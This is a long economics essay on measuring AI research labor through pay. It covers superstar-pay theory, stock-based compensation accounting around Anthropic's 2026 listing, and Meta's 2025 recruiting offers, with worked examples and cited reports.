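The primes mean the change from one rank to the next. The extra pay for a slightly better executive equals the extra value they create at a firm of that size. Adding up these differences from the bottom of the ranking gives each executive's pay.

In a hypothetical example, three AI companies have yearly compute budgets of $10 billion, $5 billion and $1 billion. Each hires one of three lead researchers, and each researcher gets 0.1% more out of a compute budget than the next best. The smallest company pays the third best $0.5 million, the most she could earn in another field. It would gain $1 million by replacing her with the second best, so the middle company must pay the second best at least $1.5 million. The middle company would gain $5 million by replacing the second best with the best, so the largest company must pay the best at least $6.5 million.

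If all three compute budgets double, these minimum salaries become $0.5 million, $2.5 million and $12.5 million. The best researcher's pay nearly doubles, though no one's ability has changed. It would rise just as much if only the two smaller companies doubled their budgets, because it depends on what rivals would offer. Pay can therefore rise at a company whose own research hasn't changed.

Tiny differences in talent can produce large differences in pay. Gabaix and Landier estimate that replacing the 250th-best American chief executive with the best would increase the firm's value by only 0.016%, yet in their model the best earns over 500% more. They find that the pay of American chief executives rose sixfold between 1980 and 2003, about as much as the market value of large companies. In the main version of their model, growth in company size explains the whole rise.

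A rise in pay alongside company values has other possible explanations. Boards may have let executives take more than they were worth, although Gabaix and Landier point out that if this were the only cause, the average executive would have been "stealing" about 80% of their pay. In their own model, a few badly run firms could also raise pay everywhere, because other firms have to match their offers.

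A fall in company values is a better test, because executives are unlikely to lose much talent in two years. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat's *CEO Pay and Firm Size* examines the years around the 2008 financial crisis, which the original study didn't cover. Average firm value fell by 17% between 2007 and 2009, and chief executives' pay fell by 28%. Over the next two years, firm value rose by 19% and pay by 22%. Pay fell further than the simplest version of the theory implies, but it moved in the predicted direction both times.

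### How much weight a star researcher should get

Suppose a researcher can get 1% more out of any compute budget. With a budget of $1 billion a year, her work is worth $10 million a year. If the budget grows to $10 billion, it is worth $100 million, though she is no more skilled and works no harder. Her pay will rise to match only if few others can do the same. If a hundred people could find the same improvement, the company could hire whichever of them would accept the lowest pay.

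A measure of research input should still count her as one researcher, even though her marginal product in money has risen tenfold. A company deciding how hard to try to keep her should use the tenfold figure. But returns to research compare effort with the growth of algorithmic efficiency, and a 1% improvement is 1% on either budget. If she finds one such improvement every year, she adds the same amount to efficiency growth as before. Counting her as ten people would show a large rise in effort with no faster progress, making the estimate of r too low.

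The tenfold rise still matters when comparing her with colleagues whose savings don't grow with the budget. Suppose the company also employs 50 engineers who each save it $1 million a year in compute. Each engineer's saving was 0.1% of the budget when it was $1 billion and is 0.01% now that it is $10 billion, so the star was worth ten engineers and is now worth a hundred. If everyone earns what they save, her pay has risen from $10 million to $100 million while theirs has stayed at $1 million.

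A wage-weighted labor index handles this fairly well. If nobody joins or leaves, the index stays at 1.00, while payroll rises from $60 million to $150 million. If the company then hires a second researcher just as good, the growth in labor depends on which year's pay the analyst uses:

| Measure | Growth after hiring a second star |
|---|---|
| Old pay as weights | 1.17 times |
| Averaged payroll shares | 1.40 times |
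| New pay as weights | 1.67 times |
| Raw payroll | 4.17 times |

The old weights measure how much a second star researcher would have added with the smaller compute budget, while the new weights measure how much she adds with the current one. Most of the growth in raw payroll comes from the first star's raise.

A bigger compute budget might also help her find better ideas. With more experiments she might improve efficiency by 2% a year instead of 1%, so her marginal product would rise in research terms as well as in money. But the compute for those experiments is already part of research input, so adding the rise in her pay would count it again. Suppose research follows:

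R = L^0.4 × E^0.6

Here E is experimental compute. If E grows tenfold and labor stays the same, research input grows by a factor of 10^0.6, or about 3.98. The marginal product of labor rises by the same factor. An analyst who treats the matching rise in pay as additional labor would calculate a growth factor of 3.98^0.4 × 10^0.6, or about 6.92, and overstate research input by about three-quarters.

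Payroll alone would give the right answer in this example. Labor's share of spending is fixed at 40% under this formula, so payroll grows 3.98 times, the same as total research. An analyst with no data on compute might find payroll useful for this reason. But payroll tracks research only if the value of a unit of research stays constant, and a tenfold larger compute budget makes each 1% improvement worth ten times as much.

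### When high pay brings in more researchers

A raise that adds no research labor today may add some later. High pay attracts people from other fields, students choosing what to study, and researchers from abroad. Some of what a company pays its best researchers may also be for teaching others. On this view, high pay is an early sign of growth in research labor, and removing the whole raise as a change in price would leave out some of that growth.

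This is a good argument for using pay to forecast labor, but a weaker one for using it to measure labor in the current year. Suppose salaries double in one year because companies want more researchers, but the number of researchers stays the same. Three years later, newcomers have increased the workforce by 60%, and salaries have fallen to 1.25 times their original level. Payroll is twice its original level at both dates, so it would show labor doubling in the first year and not growing over the next three, when the newcomers arrived.

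David and Hall describe similar swings after the American government expanded and then cut large programs in space, energy and defense. Salaries overshot and fell back, but the people who had trained for the work remained. Teaching causes a similar timing problem. If an index counts a senior researcher's teaching time as research, and later counts the better work of the people she taught, it counts the same investment twice.

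The supply of newcomers may also respond weakly. Romer's *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* (2000) argued that American policy had encouraged companies to hire scientists without checking whether universities would train more of them. He thought the way universities were organized limited their response. Goolsbee accepted that research subsidies could draw people into science but, according to Forbes ASAP, thought raising everyone's salary was a roundabout way to do it. AI companies can recruit from software engineering and physics without waiting for new graduates, so supply may respond faster than it did in Romer's example. They still need people to teach the recruits and enough compute for them to practice on.

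Two kinds of data would help settle how much of the growth in payroll is new labor. The first is pay for the same job at the same grade over several years, so that promotions and changes in the mix of staff don't affect it. The second is the number of people entering the field, excluding researchers who move between AI companies and engineers whose employer has only changed their title. If pay for an unchanged grade doubled over three years and the number of researchers rose by 45%, the elasticity of supply would be about 0.54, the same as in GATE. If the number of researchers rose fourfold, the elasticity would be 2, and two-thirds of the growth in payroll would be labor.

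Even then, pay and entry could rise together for some other reason, such as public excitement about AI. To address this, an analyst could adapt Goolsbee's comparison of engineers close to defense with those far from it. When an AI company suddenly gets much more compute, the analyst could compare changes in pay for its researchers who train models and its engineers whose work doesn't depend on compute. If the theory of scale is right, pay should rise mainly for the researchers, and rivals should have to raise pay for similar researchers too. A cut in compute budgets would be even more informative, because researchers don't become less skilled when their company buys fewer chips.

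## Pay in shares and the price of the company

Shares made up 63% of Anthropic's personnel cost in the third quarter of 2026, so any measure of research labor based on its payroll depends on how the analyst values them. An award can triple in value between the day an employee accepts it and the day she can sell the shares, with no change in her work.

### How a share award becomes a cost

AI companies mostly make two kinds of share award. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to give the employee a share later. A stock option is a right to buy a share at a price set in advance, so it pays off only if the share price rises above that price. An employee usually has to stay for several years to earn all of either award, and the part already earned is described as "vested".

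Under American accounting rules, a company estimates what a share award is worth on the day it grants the award. This estimate is called the grant-date fair value. For an RSU, it is the estimated price of a share. For an option, it comes from a formula that uses the share price, how much that price tends to move and how long the option lasts. The company records this amount as a cost over the years in which the employee earns the award and generally doesn't revise it when the share price changes. Awards that the company must pay in cash are an exception, because their cost follows the share price until payment. A private company has no market price, so it hires valuers, who usually value ordinary shares below the price that investors pay for shares with extra rights.

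Some private companies also give employees nothing from their share awards until the company lists its shares or another company buys it. Accountants don't treat a listing as probable until it happens, so the company records no cost before then. When it lists, it records the cost of the awards for work employees have already done. Airbnb, for example, recorded $2.8 billion for awards from earlier years in the last quarter of 2020, when it went public.

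Companies also have to record the cost of these awards unevenly. They treat each year's portion as a separate award that began on the grant date, so the portion that vests after two years is spread over two years, and so on. For a $4 million award that vests in four equal yearly portions, the recorded cost is:

| Year | Equal amounts | Front-loaded | Front-loaded, with a listing at the end of year 3 |
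|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 million | $2.08 million | $0 |
| 2 | $1.00 million | $1.08 million | $0 |
| 3 | $1.00 million | $0.58 million | $3.75 million |
| 4 | $1.00 million | $0.25 million | $0.25 million |

The employee does the same amount of work every year, but an analyst who measured her labor by the last column would find none of it for two years and almost all of it in the third.

### Anthropic's accounts before and after its listing

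Anthropic seems to have awards of both kinds. *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) reports that its founders hold RSUs that start to pay out only after the listing, in quarterly installments and only while the founders stay. Under the usual rules, those awards would have added nothing to Anthropic's costs before it listed in November 2026. But it recorded $1.07 billion of stock-based compensation in the third quarter, so it must have been recording the cost of other awards as employees earned them.

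The founders' awards alone would produce only a small charge on listing. Dario and Daniela Amodei each received about 2.9 million RSUs in 2026, and Gerut infers from the other five founders' holdings that they received the same, which makes about 21 million units. That is about 2% of the 1.03 billion RSUs that EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* reports from the final prospectus.

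A larger charge is still possible. The total of 1.03 billion covers only units that employees had not finished earning by November 19. If ordinary staff also held units whose only remaining condition was the listing, Anthropic would record the cost of those units in its fourth quarter. An analyst should spread any such charge over the years when employees did the work.

Personnel cost excludes the $2.0 billion of donation-matching charges in the third quarter, so those charges don't distort the figure for share pay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports an adjusted operating margin of 15% for that quarter, which leaves out both the charges and stock-based compensation. Because the adjusted accounts omit stock-based compensation, they can't be used to measure labor.

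Net losses are an even worse guide to spending. Anthropic lost $23.3 billion in the third quarter, but Nolan attributes most of the loss to the rising value of its convertible notes, loans that lenders can exchange for shares.

Lower share pay accounted for part of the fall in Anthropic's cost per employee during 2026, although investors' valuation of the company rose. If headcount grew steadily, annualized stock-based compensation per employee fell from at least $1.16 million in the first half to $0.91 million in the third quarter. An employee share sale early in the year may partly explain this. When a company buys shares from its staff for more than their estimated fair value, it has to record the excess as compensation, even though they did no extra work. Front-loaded costs could also have contributed.

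### Four values for one award

Investors valued Anthropic at $350 billion in a funding round before its early 2026 share sale (Wilson, 2026, *AI liquidity*) and at $965 billion in its May round (Anthropic, 2026). An employee who received $1 million of shares at the first valuation would hold shares worth about 965 / 350 times as much at the second, or about $2.76 million.

The figure of $2.76 million is too high, because the $965 billion includes $65 billion that investors had just paid for new shares. Without that money the company was worth $900 billion, and the award would be worth at most 900 / 350 × $1 million, or $2.57 million. Any other new shares, such as awards to colleagues, would reduce the award's value further. An analyst who knows the price per share can use it instead of the company's total value and avoid these corrections.

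Now suppose that the whole award vests when it is worth $2.57 million, and the employee sells after the price has fallen by a fifth. When she took the job, she would have accepted $700,000 in cash instead of the shares. Her award then has four values:

| Value | Amount | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting cost | $1.00 million | Estimated share price on the day of the award |
| Worth on vesting | $2.57 million | Share price when she has earned the shares |
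| Sale proceeds before tax | $2.06 million | Share price when she sells |
| Worth to her when she accepted | $0.70 million | Her wealth, expectations and attitude to risk |

The accounting cost is the best of these measures of research input, provided the analyst moves any charge recorded at listing back to the years when researchers earned the shares. This is because a company decides on an award by comparing the researcher's cost with what it expects her to add, before anyone knows what the shares will later be worth.

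Valuing shares at their current price would also give different weights to equally good researchers. Suppose the company hires a second researcher after its valuation has risen and gives her $1 million of shares, as it gave the first. Grant-date values count the two equally, but current prices count the first as 2.57 times the second, only because the first joined earlier.

The gap can be far larger than this. Gerut reports that the filing valued the Amodeis' stock and options for 2025 at about $13 million combined, and that they would be worth about $330 million, roughly 25 times as much, if the company were worth $2 trillion. For the whole company, EconoTimes multiplied all outstanding options and RSUs by the offering price of $83 and got $232.5 billion, or $43.9 million per employee. That is more than 50 times Anthropic's annualized stock-based compensation for the third quarter. Part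 of the $232.5 billion is for work that employees have not yet done. Much of the rest is a gain on old options, since employees can buy the 1.77 billion shares under option for an average of $2.91 each.

Accounting cost lags changes in the price of labor. Suppose a company has long awarded $100 million of shares a year, spreading the cost of each year's awards equally over four years, and then doubles its awards. Its recorded cost rises to $125 million in the first year and reaches $200 million only in the fourth. If the company is hiring twice as many people at the same price, the recorded cost is about right, because its workforce also grows gradually. If it is hiring the same number at twice the price, the recorded cost mixes old and new prices. An analyst who wants the current price of a researcher should therefore use the value of new awards, divided by the years they cover.

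Grant-date values can also give too little weight to long-serving employees. An employee whose old shares have tripled in value may stay with the company without a new award, so her recorded cost can be lower than that of a new colleague who does the same work.

### When employees sell

Proceeds from share sales are a poor measure of labor because they depend on when a company lets its staff sell. Wilson, citing the news site The Information, puts private share sales at OpenAI and Anthropic at an estimated $14 billion over five years, including sales by early investors. OpenAI's employees received more than $9 billion in at least eight sales. Anthropic organized its first sale in May 2025, after investors valued the company at $58 billion, and another in early 2026.

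In October 2025, about 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, an average of about $11 million each, according to press reports. An index based on sale proceeds would put up to 73% of OpenAI's share pay over five years into that month, even though the sellers had earned the shares over several years and some had already left the company.

General data on private share sales may miss the largest ones. According to figures Wilson cites from Carta, which keeps share records for private firms, staff at private companies sold about $1.7 billion of shares in all of 2025. OpenAI's October sale was almost four times as large.

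A listing doesn't remove the problem. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, reports that Anthropic's staff, apart from the founders, could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company's 2026 results. Of the 980 million shares in the offering, 23.6 million come from existing shareholders (Anthropic, 2026), and these are worth about $2 billion at $83 each. Those shareholders may not be employees. Some staff will also sell mainly to pay tax, which Wilson notes can fall due before they are allowed to sell any shares.

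### What employees think their shares are worth

*Stock Options for Undiversified Executives* (2002), by the economists Brian Hall and Kevin Murphy, compares what a stock option costs the company with what it is worth to an executive. The cost is what an outside investor would pay for the option, and its worth to the executive is the amount of cash that would make her equally well off. An investor can spread money over many companies, but an executive may have her job and most of her savings tied to one. Hall and Murphy found that a risk-averse executive with much of her wealth in the company values an option well below its cost.

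A simple example with shares shows why. Suppose an employee has other wealth of w, in millions of dollars, and a $1 million award that is equally likely to end up worth $1.8 million or $0.2 million. With a common assumption about risk aversion (a coefficient of 2), the cash value v that she puts on the award satisfies:

1 / (w + v) = ½ × [1 / (w + 1.8) + 1 / (w + 0.2)]

| Other wealth | Value of the award to her | Discount |
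|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | $0.57 million | 43% |
| $1 million | $0.68 million | 32% |
| $10 million | $0.94 million | 6% |

Richer employees discount share awards less because a loss hurts them less. Researchers who have already sold millions of dollars of shares may therefore accept a smaller new award for the same work than they would have before.

Other employees may value shares at more than they cost the company. In *Employee Sentiment and Stock Option Compensation* (2007), Nittai Bergman and Dirk Jenter asked why many companies give options to ordinary staff, who should dislike the risk and can do little to affect the share price. They found that these employees received more options after the company's shares had performed well, when staff were more likely to be overoptimistic.

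In their model, employees' optimism alone doesn't make paying in shares worthwhile for the employer, because optimistic employees could buy the company's shares on the market. The employer gains only if employees will give up more pay for the award than comparable shares would cost them. That seems more likely at a private AI company, whose shares its staff can't easily buy elsewhere. After Anthropic listed, employees could buy its shares at the market price, so it should now be harder for the company to save money by paying in RSUs.

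Neither study covers AI researchers, who may know more about their company's prospects than investors do. An Anthropic employee who expected her shares to rise steeply in early 2025 would have been right, so employees who value their shares above the accounting cost aren't necessarily mistaken.

Changes in these attitudes can make the same researcher look cheaper or more expensive. Suppose she wants $300,000 in salary and shares she values at $700,000. If she values shares at 30% less than their accounting cost, the company has to give her $1 million of them, for a total cost of $1.3 million. If she later values them at 30% more than their accounting cost, $538,000 of shares is enough, and her total cost falls to $838,000. Measured by payroll, her labor would appear to fall by 36%.

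### Whether share pay is a real cost

A skeptic could argue that an analyst should ignore share pay because it is speculation. An AI company's share price depends on what investors expect the company to earn many years from now, and a change in those expectations has nothing to do with how much research its staff did last quarter.

A company that gives shares to its staff could have sold them to investors instead. When Anthropic went public, a $1 million award at the offering price used about 12,000 shares. The company could have sold those shares for about $1 million and spent the money on chips, so paying a researcher in shares meant giving up real resources, as paying her in cash would have.

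This reply justifies counting an award at its value on the day the company makes it, but not adding later gains, which the company didn't choose to spend on research. The speculation argument is a good reason to exclude those gains, but it doesn't justify leaving out shares altogether.

Private companies may also be less careful with shares than with cash. Muppidi and Mascarenhas point out in *AI Investors’ Dilution Dilemma; Dueling Open Letters for Maguire* that stock-based compensation typically doesn't reduce cash flow until a company goes public, so founders and investors worry about it less, even though new shares reduce the existing owners' stakes. They report that OpenAI's stock-based compensation was $4.4 billion in 2024, or 119% of its revenue, and more than five times the previous year's figure. If a company treats shares as nearly free, it may hire people who add less than they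 cost, and their pay will overstate their marginal product.

Managers who expect the share price to rise, by contrast, have reason to see staff as costing more than the accounts show. If they think the shares are worth twice the current price, and shares make up 63% of personnel cost, they would see staff as costing 1.63 times the recorded amount. If they divide the budget on that basis and labor's true elasticity is 40%, labor would get only 29% of recorded research spending. An analyst using accounting cost would then give too much weight to the growth of compute.

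### Salary series and market-price series

A series built from visa filings or job advertisements follows only base salary. Total pay equals salary divided by salary's share of the total, so:

growth of total pay = growth of salary − growth of salary's share

Suppose salaries rise 10% a year for three years, while their share of total pay falls from 60% to 30%. Total pay per person rises by a factor of 2.66, but a salary series shows only 1.33. Estimating total pay by assuming that salary is always 40% of compensation, as Whitfill and Wu did, would also give 1.33.

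The effect on measured labor depends on how the analyst uses the series. If the company doubles its staff over those three years and the mix of people stays the same, the results are:

| Calculation | Measured growth in labor |
|---|---|
| Full payroll, unadjusted | 5.32 times |
| Salary payroll, unadjusted | 2.66 times |
| Full payroll divided by salary | 4.00 times |
| Salary payroll divided by salary | 2.00 times |
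| Full payroll divided by total pay | 2.00 times |

Dividing a payroll that includes shares by a wage that leaves them out doubles the measured growth. Leaving shares out of both gives the right growth here but can still weight researchers wrongly. If a senior researcher receives $400,000 in salary and $1.6 million in shares, and a junior receives $200,000 of each, the senior counts as two juniors on salary and five on total pay.

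A series that values shares at their market price has the opposite problem, because it changes whenever investors' mood does. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's share price reached $115.10 on the first day of trading, 39% above the offering price. With 63% of pay in shares, a payroll series at market prices would have risen by about 24% that day.

The fall in AI companies' share prices in late 2026 would have lowered a series that values share pay at market prices. At a company that pays 60% of compensation in shares, a 25% fall in the share price cuts payroll at market value by 15%. If the company also increased its staff by 10%, the series would still fall by about 6.5%. An analyst who mistook that for a fall in research input would overestimate the returns to research.

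Accounting cost may rise after the share price falls, because companies sometimes give extra shares to employees whose awards have lost value. If a $1 million award falls to $750,000 before any of it vests and the company adds $250,000 in shares to keep the researcher, her shares are worth $1 million again. The company still must record the original $1 million, so the total cost is $1.25 million for the same work.

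## Bargaining power and the 2025 bidding for top researchers

In the summer of 2025, after Meta's Llama 4 model met a tepid reception, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was recruiting AI researchers for a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Lutz (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam*, reports packages of up to $300 million over four years, or $75 million a year, when senior research scientists at Meta earned about $581,000 a year. An analyst who weighted researchers by pay would count a recruit paid the maximum as about 129 senior scientists.

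### Offers, acceptances and payments

WIRED, The New York Times, Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal first reported the main figures, mostly from unnamed people who knew about the negotiations. Nobody has published what Meta went on to pay.

| Recipient | Reported offer | Reported by | Meta's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least ten OpenAI staff | Up to $300 million over four years | WIRED | Called the report untrue | No known acceptance |
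| Matt Deitke | $250 million over four years | The New York Times | Declined to comment | Joined |
| Ruoming Pang | More than $200 million over several years | Bloomberg | Declined to comment | Joined, then left after about seven months |
| Andrew Tulloch | Up to $1.5 billion over at least six years | The Wall Street Journal | Called the description "inaccurate and ridiculous" | Refused, then joined for undisclosed pay |

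OODA Loop's *Here’s What Mark Zuckerberg Is Offering Top AI Talent* reports that Meta's offers to OpenAI staff included more than $100 million in the first year, partly in shares that recruits would own immediately. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said people had misrepresented the size and structure of the packages. Siegler, in *Meta's 'Godfather' Offer*, quotes a later WIRED report in which a person who knew the contracts said none of the OpenAI staff who moved to Meta received the $300 million offer. Ten such packages would have cost $3 billion over four years, so a pay series built from press reports of offers could include $750 million a year that nobody earned.

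The reports of $100 million signing bonuses are weaker still. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that Meta was offering his staff such bonuses and even more in yearly pay. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that this was a lie, that only a few leadership roles commanded a premium and that the $100 million combined several kinds of pay. Neither man is neutral, since Altman wanted to keep his researchers and Bosworth was speaking to colleagues who might ask for the same money. Several outlets also reported that Lucas Beyer and two colleagues had received $100 million bonuses when they moved from OpenAI's Zurich office to Meta. Beyer called this "fake news", according to Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg*.

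Deitke, a 24-year-old co-founder of the startup Vercept, is the clearest case of someone accepting a very large offer. The New York Times reported that Meta first offered him about $125 million and doubled it after he declined and met Zuckerberg. According to Benzinga's *'Zuck Reached Out And We Chatted'*, he joined and called the project "the most exciting bet I've seen in tech history". His enthusiasm suggests he might have joined for less money.

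Pang had led the team that built Apple's AI models. Bloomberg first reported his offer as "tens of millions of dollars per year" (Fortune, 2025), and the total of more than $200 million was reported days later. Apple didn't try to match it. According to Bloomberg, as quoted in 9to5Mac's *Meta offered Apple’s head of foundation models more than $200M*, Meta's packages combined a salary, a signing bonus and Meta shares, with the shares as the largest part. Recruits who gave up valuable shares in a startup could get a larger bonus, so some of the money replaced what they had lost by leaving.

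Much of the rest depended on performance targets and years of service, according to TipRanks' summary of the Bloomberg report. These conditions mattered because Pang left for OpenAI about seven months after he joined, according to Reuters' *OpenAI hires Meta AI researcher who previously led Apple's models team*. If Meta had spread $200 million evenly over four years, he would have earned about $29 million. A large signing bonus would raise that figure, and a rule that no shares vest in the first year would lower it.

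Tulloch co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass* (Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that Zuckerberg first tried to buy the company. When Murati refused, he approached more than a dozen of its roughly 50 employees. Tulloch's package would have reached $1.5 billion only with top bonuses and an extraordinary rise in Meta's share price. Stone said any package depended on the shares going up, according to Boss Hunting. Tulloch turned the offer down, and none of his colleagues left at that point. But he joined Meta in October, and a spokesperson for his old company said he had left "for personal reasons", Reuters reported.

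Some later accounts reported the offer he refused as pay he received. Kabir wrote in November 2026 that Meta had recruited a researcher with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion, and that he had left after a year. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* describes the refused package as including bonuses worth $1.5 billion, although that was the most the whole package could have been worth. 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal article, distinguishes the refused offer from the undisclosed pay he accepted months later. An analyst who counted the $1 billion as the researcher's pay might greatly overstate what he earned.

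### Why buying a company is not paying a wage

Meta recruited Alexandr Wang to head its new group by investing in the company he ran, Scale AI, which labels data for AI developers. It bought 49% of Scale in June 2025. Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised Scale, put the investment at $14.35 billion, while Weinberg, in *Meta to Pay Nearly $15 Billion for Scale AI Stake*, reported $14.8 billion before the deal closed. The press often described the investment as the price of hiring Wang. If it were his pay, it would be about three times what Anthropic spent on all its staff in the first nine months of 2026.

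Most of the money went to Scale's existing shareholders, including investment funds and former employees, and was not payment for Wang's future work. Wang owned part of Scale, so he presumably received some of it, but as payment for his stake in a company he had already built. Newcomer's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang in the Driver's Seat With Meta Deal* describes the payment as a dividend that let investors take out cash and keep some of their stake.

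Meta also got a stake in Scale that it could hold or sell, and an expanded agreement for Scale to supply it with data. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reports that only a small number of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees were likely to move to Meta. According to VectorShift's summary of Meta's results for the quarter, the stake was part of $15.1 billion of investments, separate from $27.1 billion of expenses. An analyst working from Meta's reported staff costs would therefore leave the purchase out, which is correct for nearly all of it.

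Meta may still have paid more for the stake because Wang came with it. That premium would be a cost of recruiting him, but it is very hard to estimate. Investors valued Scale at about $14 billion in 2024, when a 49% stake would have been worth $6.9 billion, or $7.5 billion less than Meta paid. In early 2025 the press reported a planned share sale that would value Scale at up to $25 billion. At $25 billion, the premium would be only $2.1 billion, and it would also have to cover the data agreement and the colleagues who moved with Wang. On the other hand, the deal may have reduced the stake's value by giving Google and OpenAI reason to stop sharing their data with Scale.

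Under American accounting rules for takeovers, a buyer generally has to record a payment as compensation if the seller would lose it by leaving the buyer's employment, and as part of the purchase price if she keeps it either way. This test is useful in cases like this, and an analyst could also apply it to Microsoft's deal with Inflection AI and Google's with Character.AI, which Axios compares with the Scale purchase. Microsoft and Google each hired the startup's leaders and paid its investors without buying the whole business.

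A firm can get the same people by hiring them or by buying the company they work for. Zuckerberg recruited from Thinking Machines and hired Daniel Gross from the startup Safe Superintelligence after failing to buy either company. If Meta had bought the companies, much of what it spent on these researchers would have been recorded as investment instead of pay, so measured research labor would have depended on the legal form of the deal.

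### The range within which pay can fall

Suppose a researcher's work is worth $40 million a year to her present lab and $100 million to a rival. Her present lab will match any offer below $40 million, so the rival has to pay at least that much. It won't pay more than $100 million. Within these limits, pay depends on how well each side bargains:

pay = 40 + b × (100 − 40)

Here b is her bargaining power, which is 0 if the rival gets the whole gain from the move and 1 if she does. She earns $40 million at b = 0, $70 million at b = 0.5 and $100 million at b = 1, and her work is the same in every case.

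The number of bidders also changes the range. Suppose that before any AI company noticed her rare skills, her best alternative was an ordinary engineering job at $2 million:

| Employers who want her | Lowest pay | Highest pay |
|---|---|---|
| Her present lab only | $2 million | $40 million |
| Her present lab and one rival | $40 million | $100 million |
| A third lab, to which she is worth $90 million | $90 million | $100 million |

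Competition brings a researcher's pay closer to what she is worth to the highest bidder. Researchers may have earned far too little before the bidding started, which is a good reply to the complaint that Meta's offers were absurd. But this correction makes the growth of pay a worse measure of the growth of labor. If a researcher's pay rises from $10 million to $90 million over a year while her work stays worth $100 million, her pay ends up close to the value of her work, but a payroll series shows a ninefold increase in her labor.

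Meta's two offers to Deitke fit this account. His ability as a researcher can't have doubled between the offers, as the pay did. Meta must have thought from the start that he might be worth more than the $125 million it first offered, or have learned during the talks that he was. By refusing that offer, he moved his pay up the range. Researchers may also have strengthened their position by sharing information. Storyboard18 reports that some of those on Zuckerberg's list allegedly formed chat groups to compare offers and plan negotiations.

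A pay offer gives a rough lower bound on what a company thinks a person is worth to it, provided the company is willing to pay what it says. The offer doesn't reveal the most the company would pay, which the theory of superstar pay implies can be very high at a company with a large compute budget. Meta spent $17 billion on capital projects in the second quarter of 2025. At that rate, $75 million a year is about 0.11% of its capital spending, so a researcher who made its chips slightly more useful could justify the cost. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* argues on these grounds that high salaries are rational for companies building data centers. That may be true, but it explains only why Meta could afford such pay. It doesn't show that researchers who earn a hundred times as much as others contribute a hundred times as much.

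Meta may also have had to pay extra because researchers preferred to work elsewhere. Several OpenAI employees told WIRED that they expected to have more impact where they were. Woo's *Inside the Great AI Talent Auction* quotes a researcher asking why anyone would join a less advanced lab just for money, and reports that many early OpenAI staff were already financially independent. Like a discount for a company's mission, such a premium distorts comparisons between employers. Measured by pay, the lab that was behind would seem to have gained more research labor than the leader lost.

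### Paying for something other than research

Companies also have motives for hiring, such as weakening a rival, that raise pay without raising the field's total research. Suppose a researcher adds $40 million a year in value to her present lab and would add only $30 million at a competitor. If the competitor would gain another $25 million because her departure delays her present lab, it can offer her up to $55 million and outbid her employer. She then earns more for doing less valuable research. There is no good evidence that Meta hired anyone mainly for this reason, and it obviously needed people who could build better models, given its weak position in 2025.

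Evidence of hiring to acquire knowledge is easier to find. Trapit Bansal, who helped create OpenAI's first reasoning model, joined Meta when Meta had no comparable public model. A recruit like Bansal can save a new employer months of failed experiments. That helps the employer a lot, but it mostly repeats progress that someone else has already made. If pay includes a premium for such knowledge, the premium should shrink once colleagues have learned it, even though the recruit works as hard as before. The field can still benefit when useful methods spread, but that benefit comes from earlier research rather than new effort.

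Rivals then have to pay to keep their own teams. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million and let new employees earn their shares sooner. A bonus of $1 million for each of 1,000 researchers would add $1 billion to payroll. If every researcher stayed as a result, the company would have the same people doing the same work as if no rival had tried to hire them. The bonuses are a real cost to the company of keeping its research going, but across the field, the rival offers and the bonuses that counter them have no net effect on the amount of research.

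Moving a researcher between labs can still change total research a little, because she may accomplish more where there are more chips per person. Suppose two labs each have 100 units of compute, but one has 100 researchers and the other has 50. Research at each is again L^0.4 × E^0.6, where L is staff and E is compute. If ten researchers move to the smaller lab, the labs' combined research rises from 175.8 to 177.4, or by 0.9%. If everyone started on $1 million and the ten now earn $10 million each, the combined payroll rises by 60%.

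The loss to the old team could easily outweigh such a gain. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, compared American inventors who had lost a co-inventor to an early death with similar inventors who had not. Eight years later, the survivors earned about 4% less, and their patents, weighted by citations, were about 15% lower. The losses were concentrated in close-knit teams. A resignation is less final than a death, but researchers at competing AI companies usually can't continue a joint project either. This may be one reason companies hire colleagues together, as Meta did with the three from Zurich.

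### What happens when inventors earn more

The 2025 hires are too few to show whether research output usually rises with such pay, but economists have studied larger groups of inventors. Akcigit and Goldschlag (2023), in *Where Have All the "Creative Talents" Gone?*, linked the patents of about 760,000 American inventors to their employment records. Inventors who joined large, established firms saw their earnings rise by about 12.6% more than inventors who joined young firms, but their inventive output fell by 6 to 11% relative to that group.

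On these figures, pay per unit of inventive output rises by about 20 to 27%. An analyst who weighted the inventors by pay would record an increase in research labor, even though patents indicate a decrease. Akcigit and Goldschlag explain the pattern with a model in which an established firm hires an inventor whose idea threatens its existing products, pays her well and leaves the idea unused.

That motive fits Meta poorly, since it was trying to catch up and had little lead to protect. The statistical pattern may also partly reflect who moves, because inventors who expect to have fewer new ideas might choose a secure job at a large firm. Firms might also move good inventors into management or keep more of their work secret, in which case patents would understate what they contribute. Even so, the study does not support the assumption that an inventor who moves for more money is doing more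 research.

Pay can also rise because an employer becomes more profitable. Kline, Petkova and colleagues (2019), in *Who Profits from Patents?*, compared American firms whose applications the patent office initially allowed with similar firms whose applications it initially rejected. For valuable patents, employees received about 30 cents of each extra dollar of surplus from the patent. The share was about twice as large for employees who had been at the firm since the year of the application. Pay for new recruits hardly changed.

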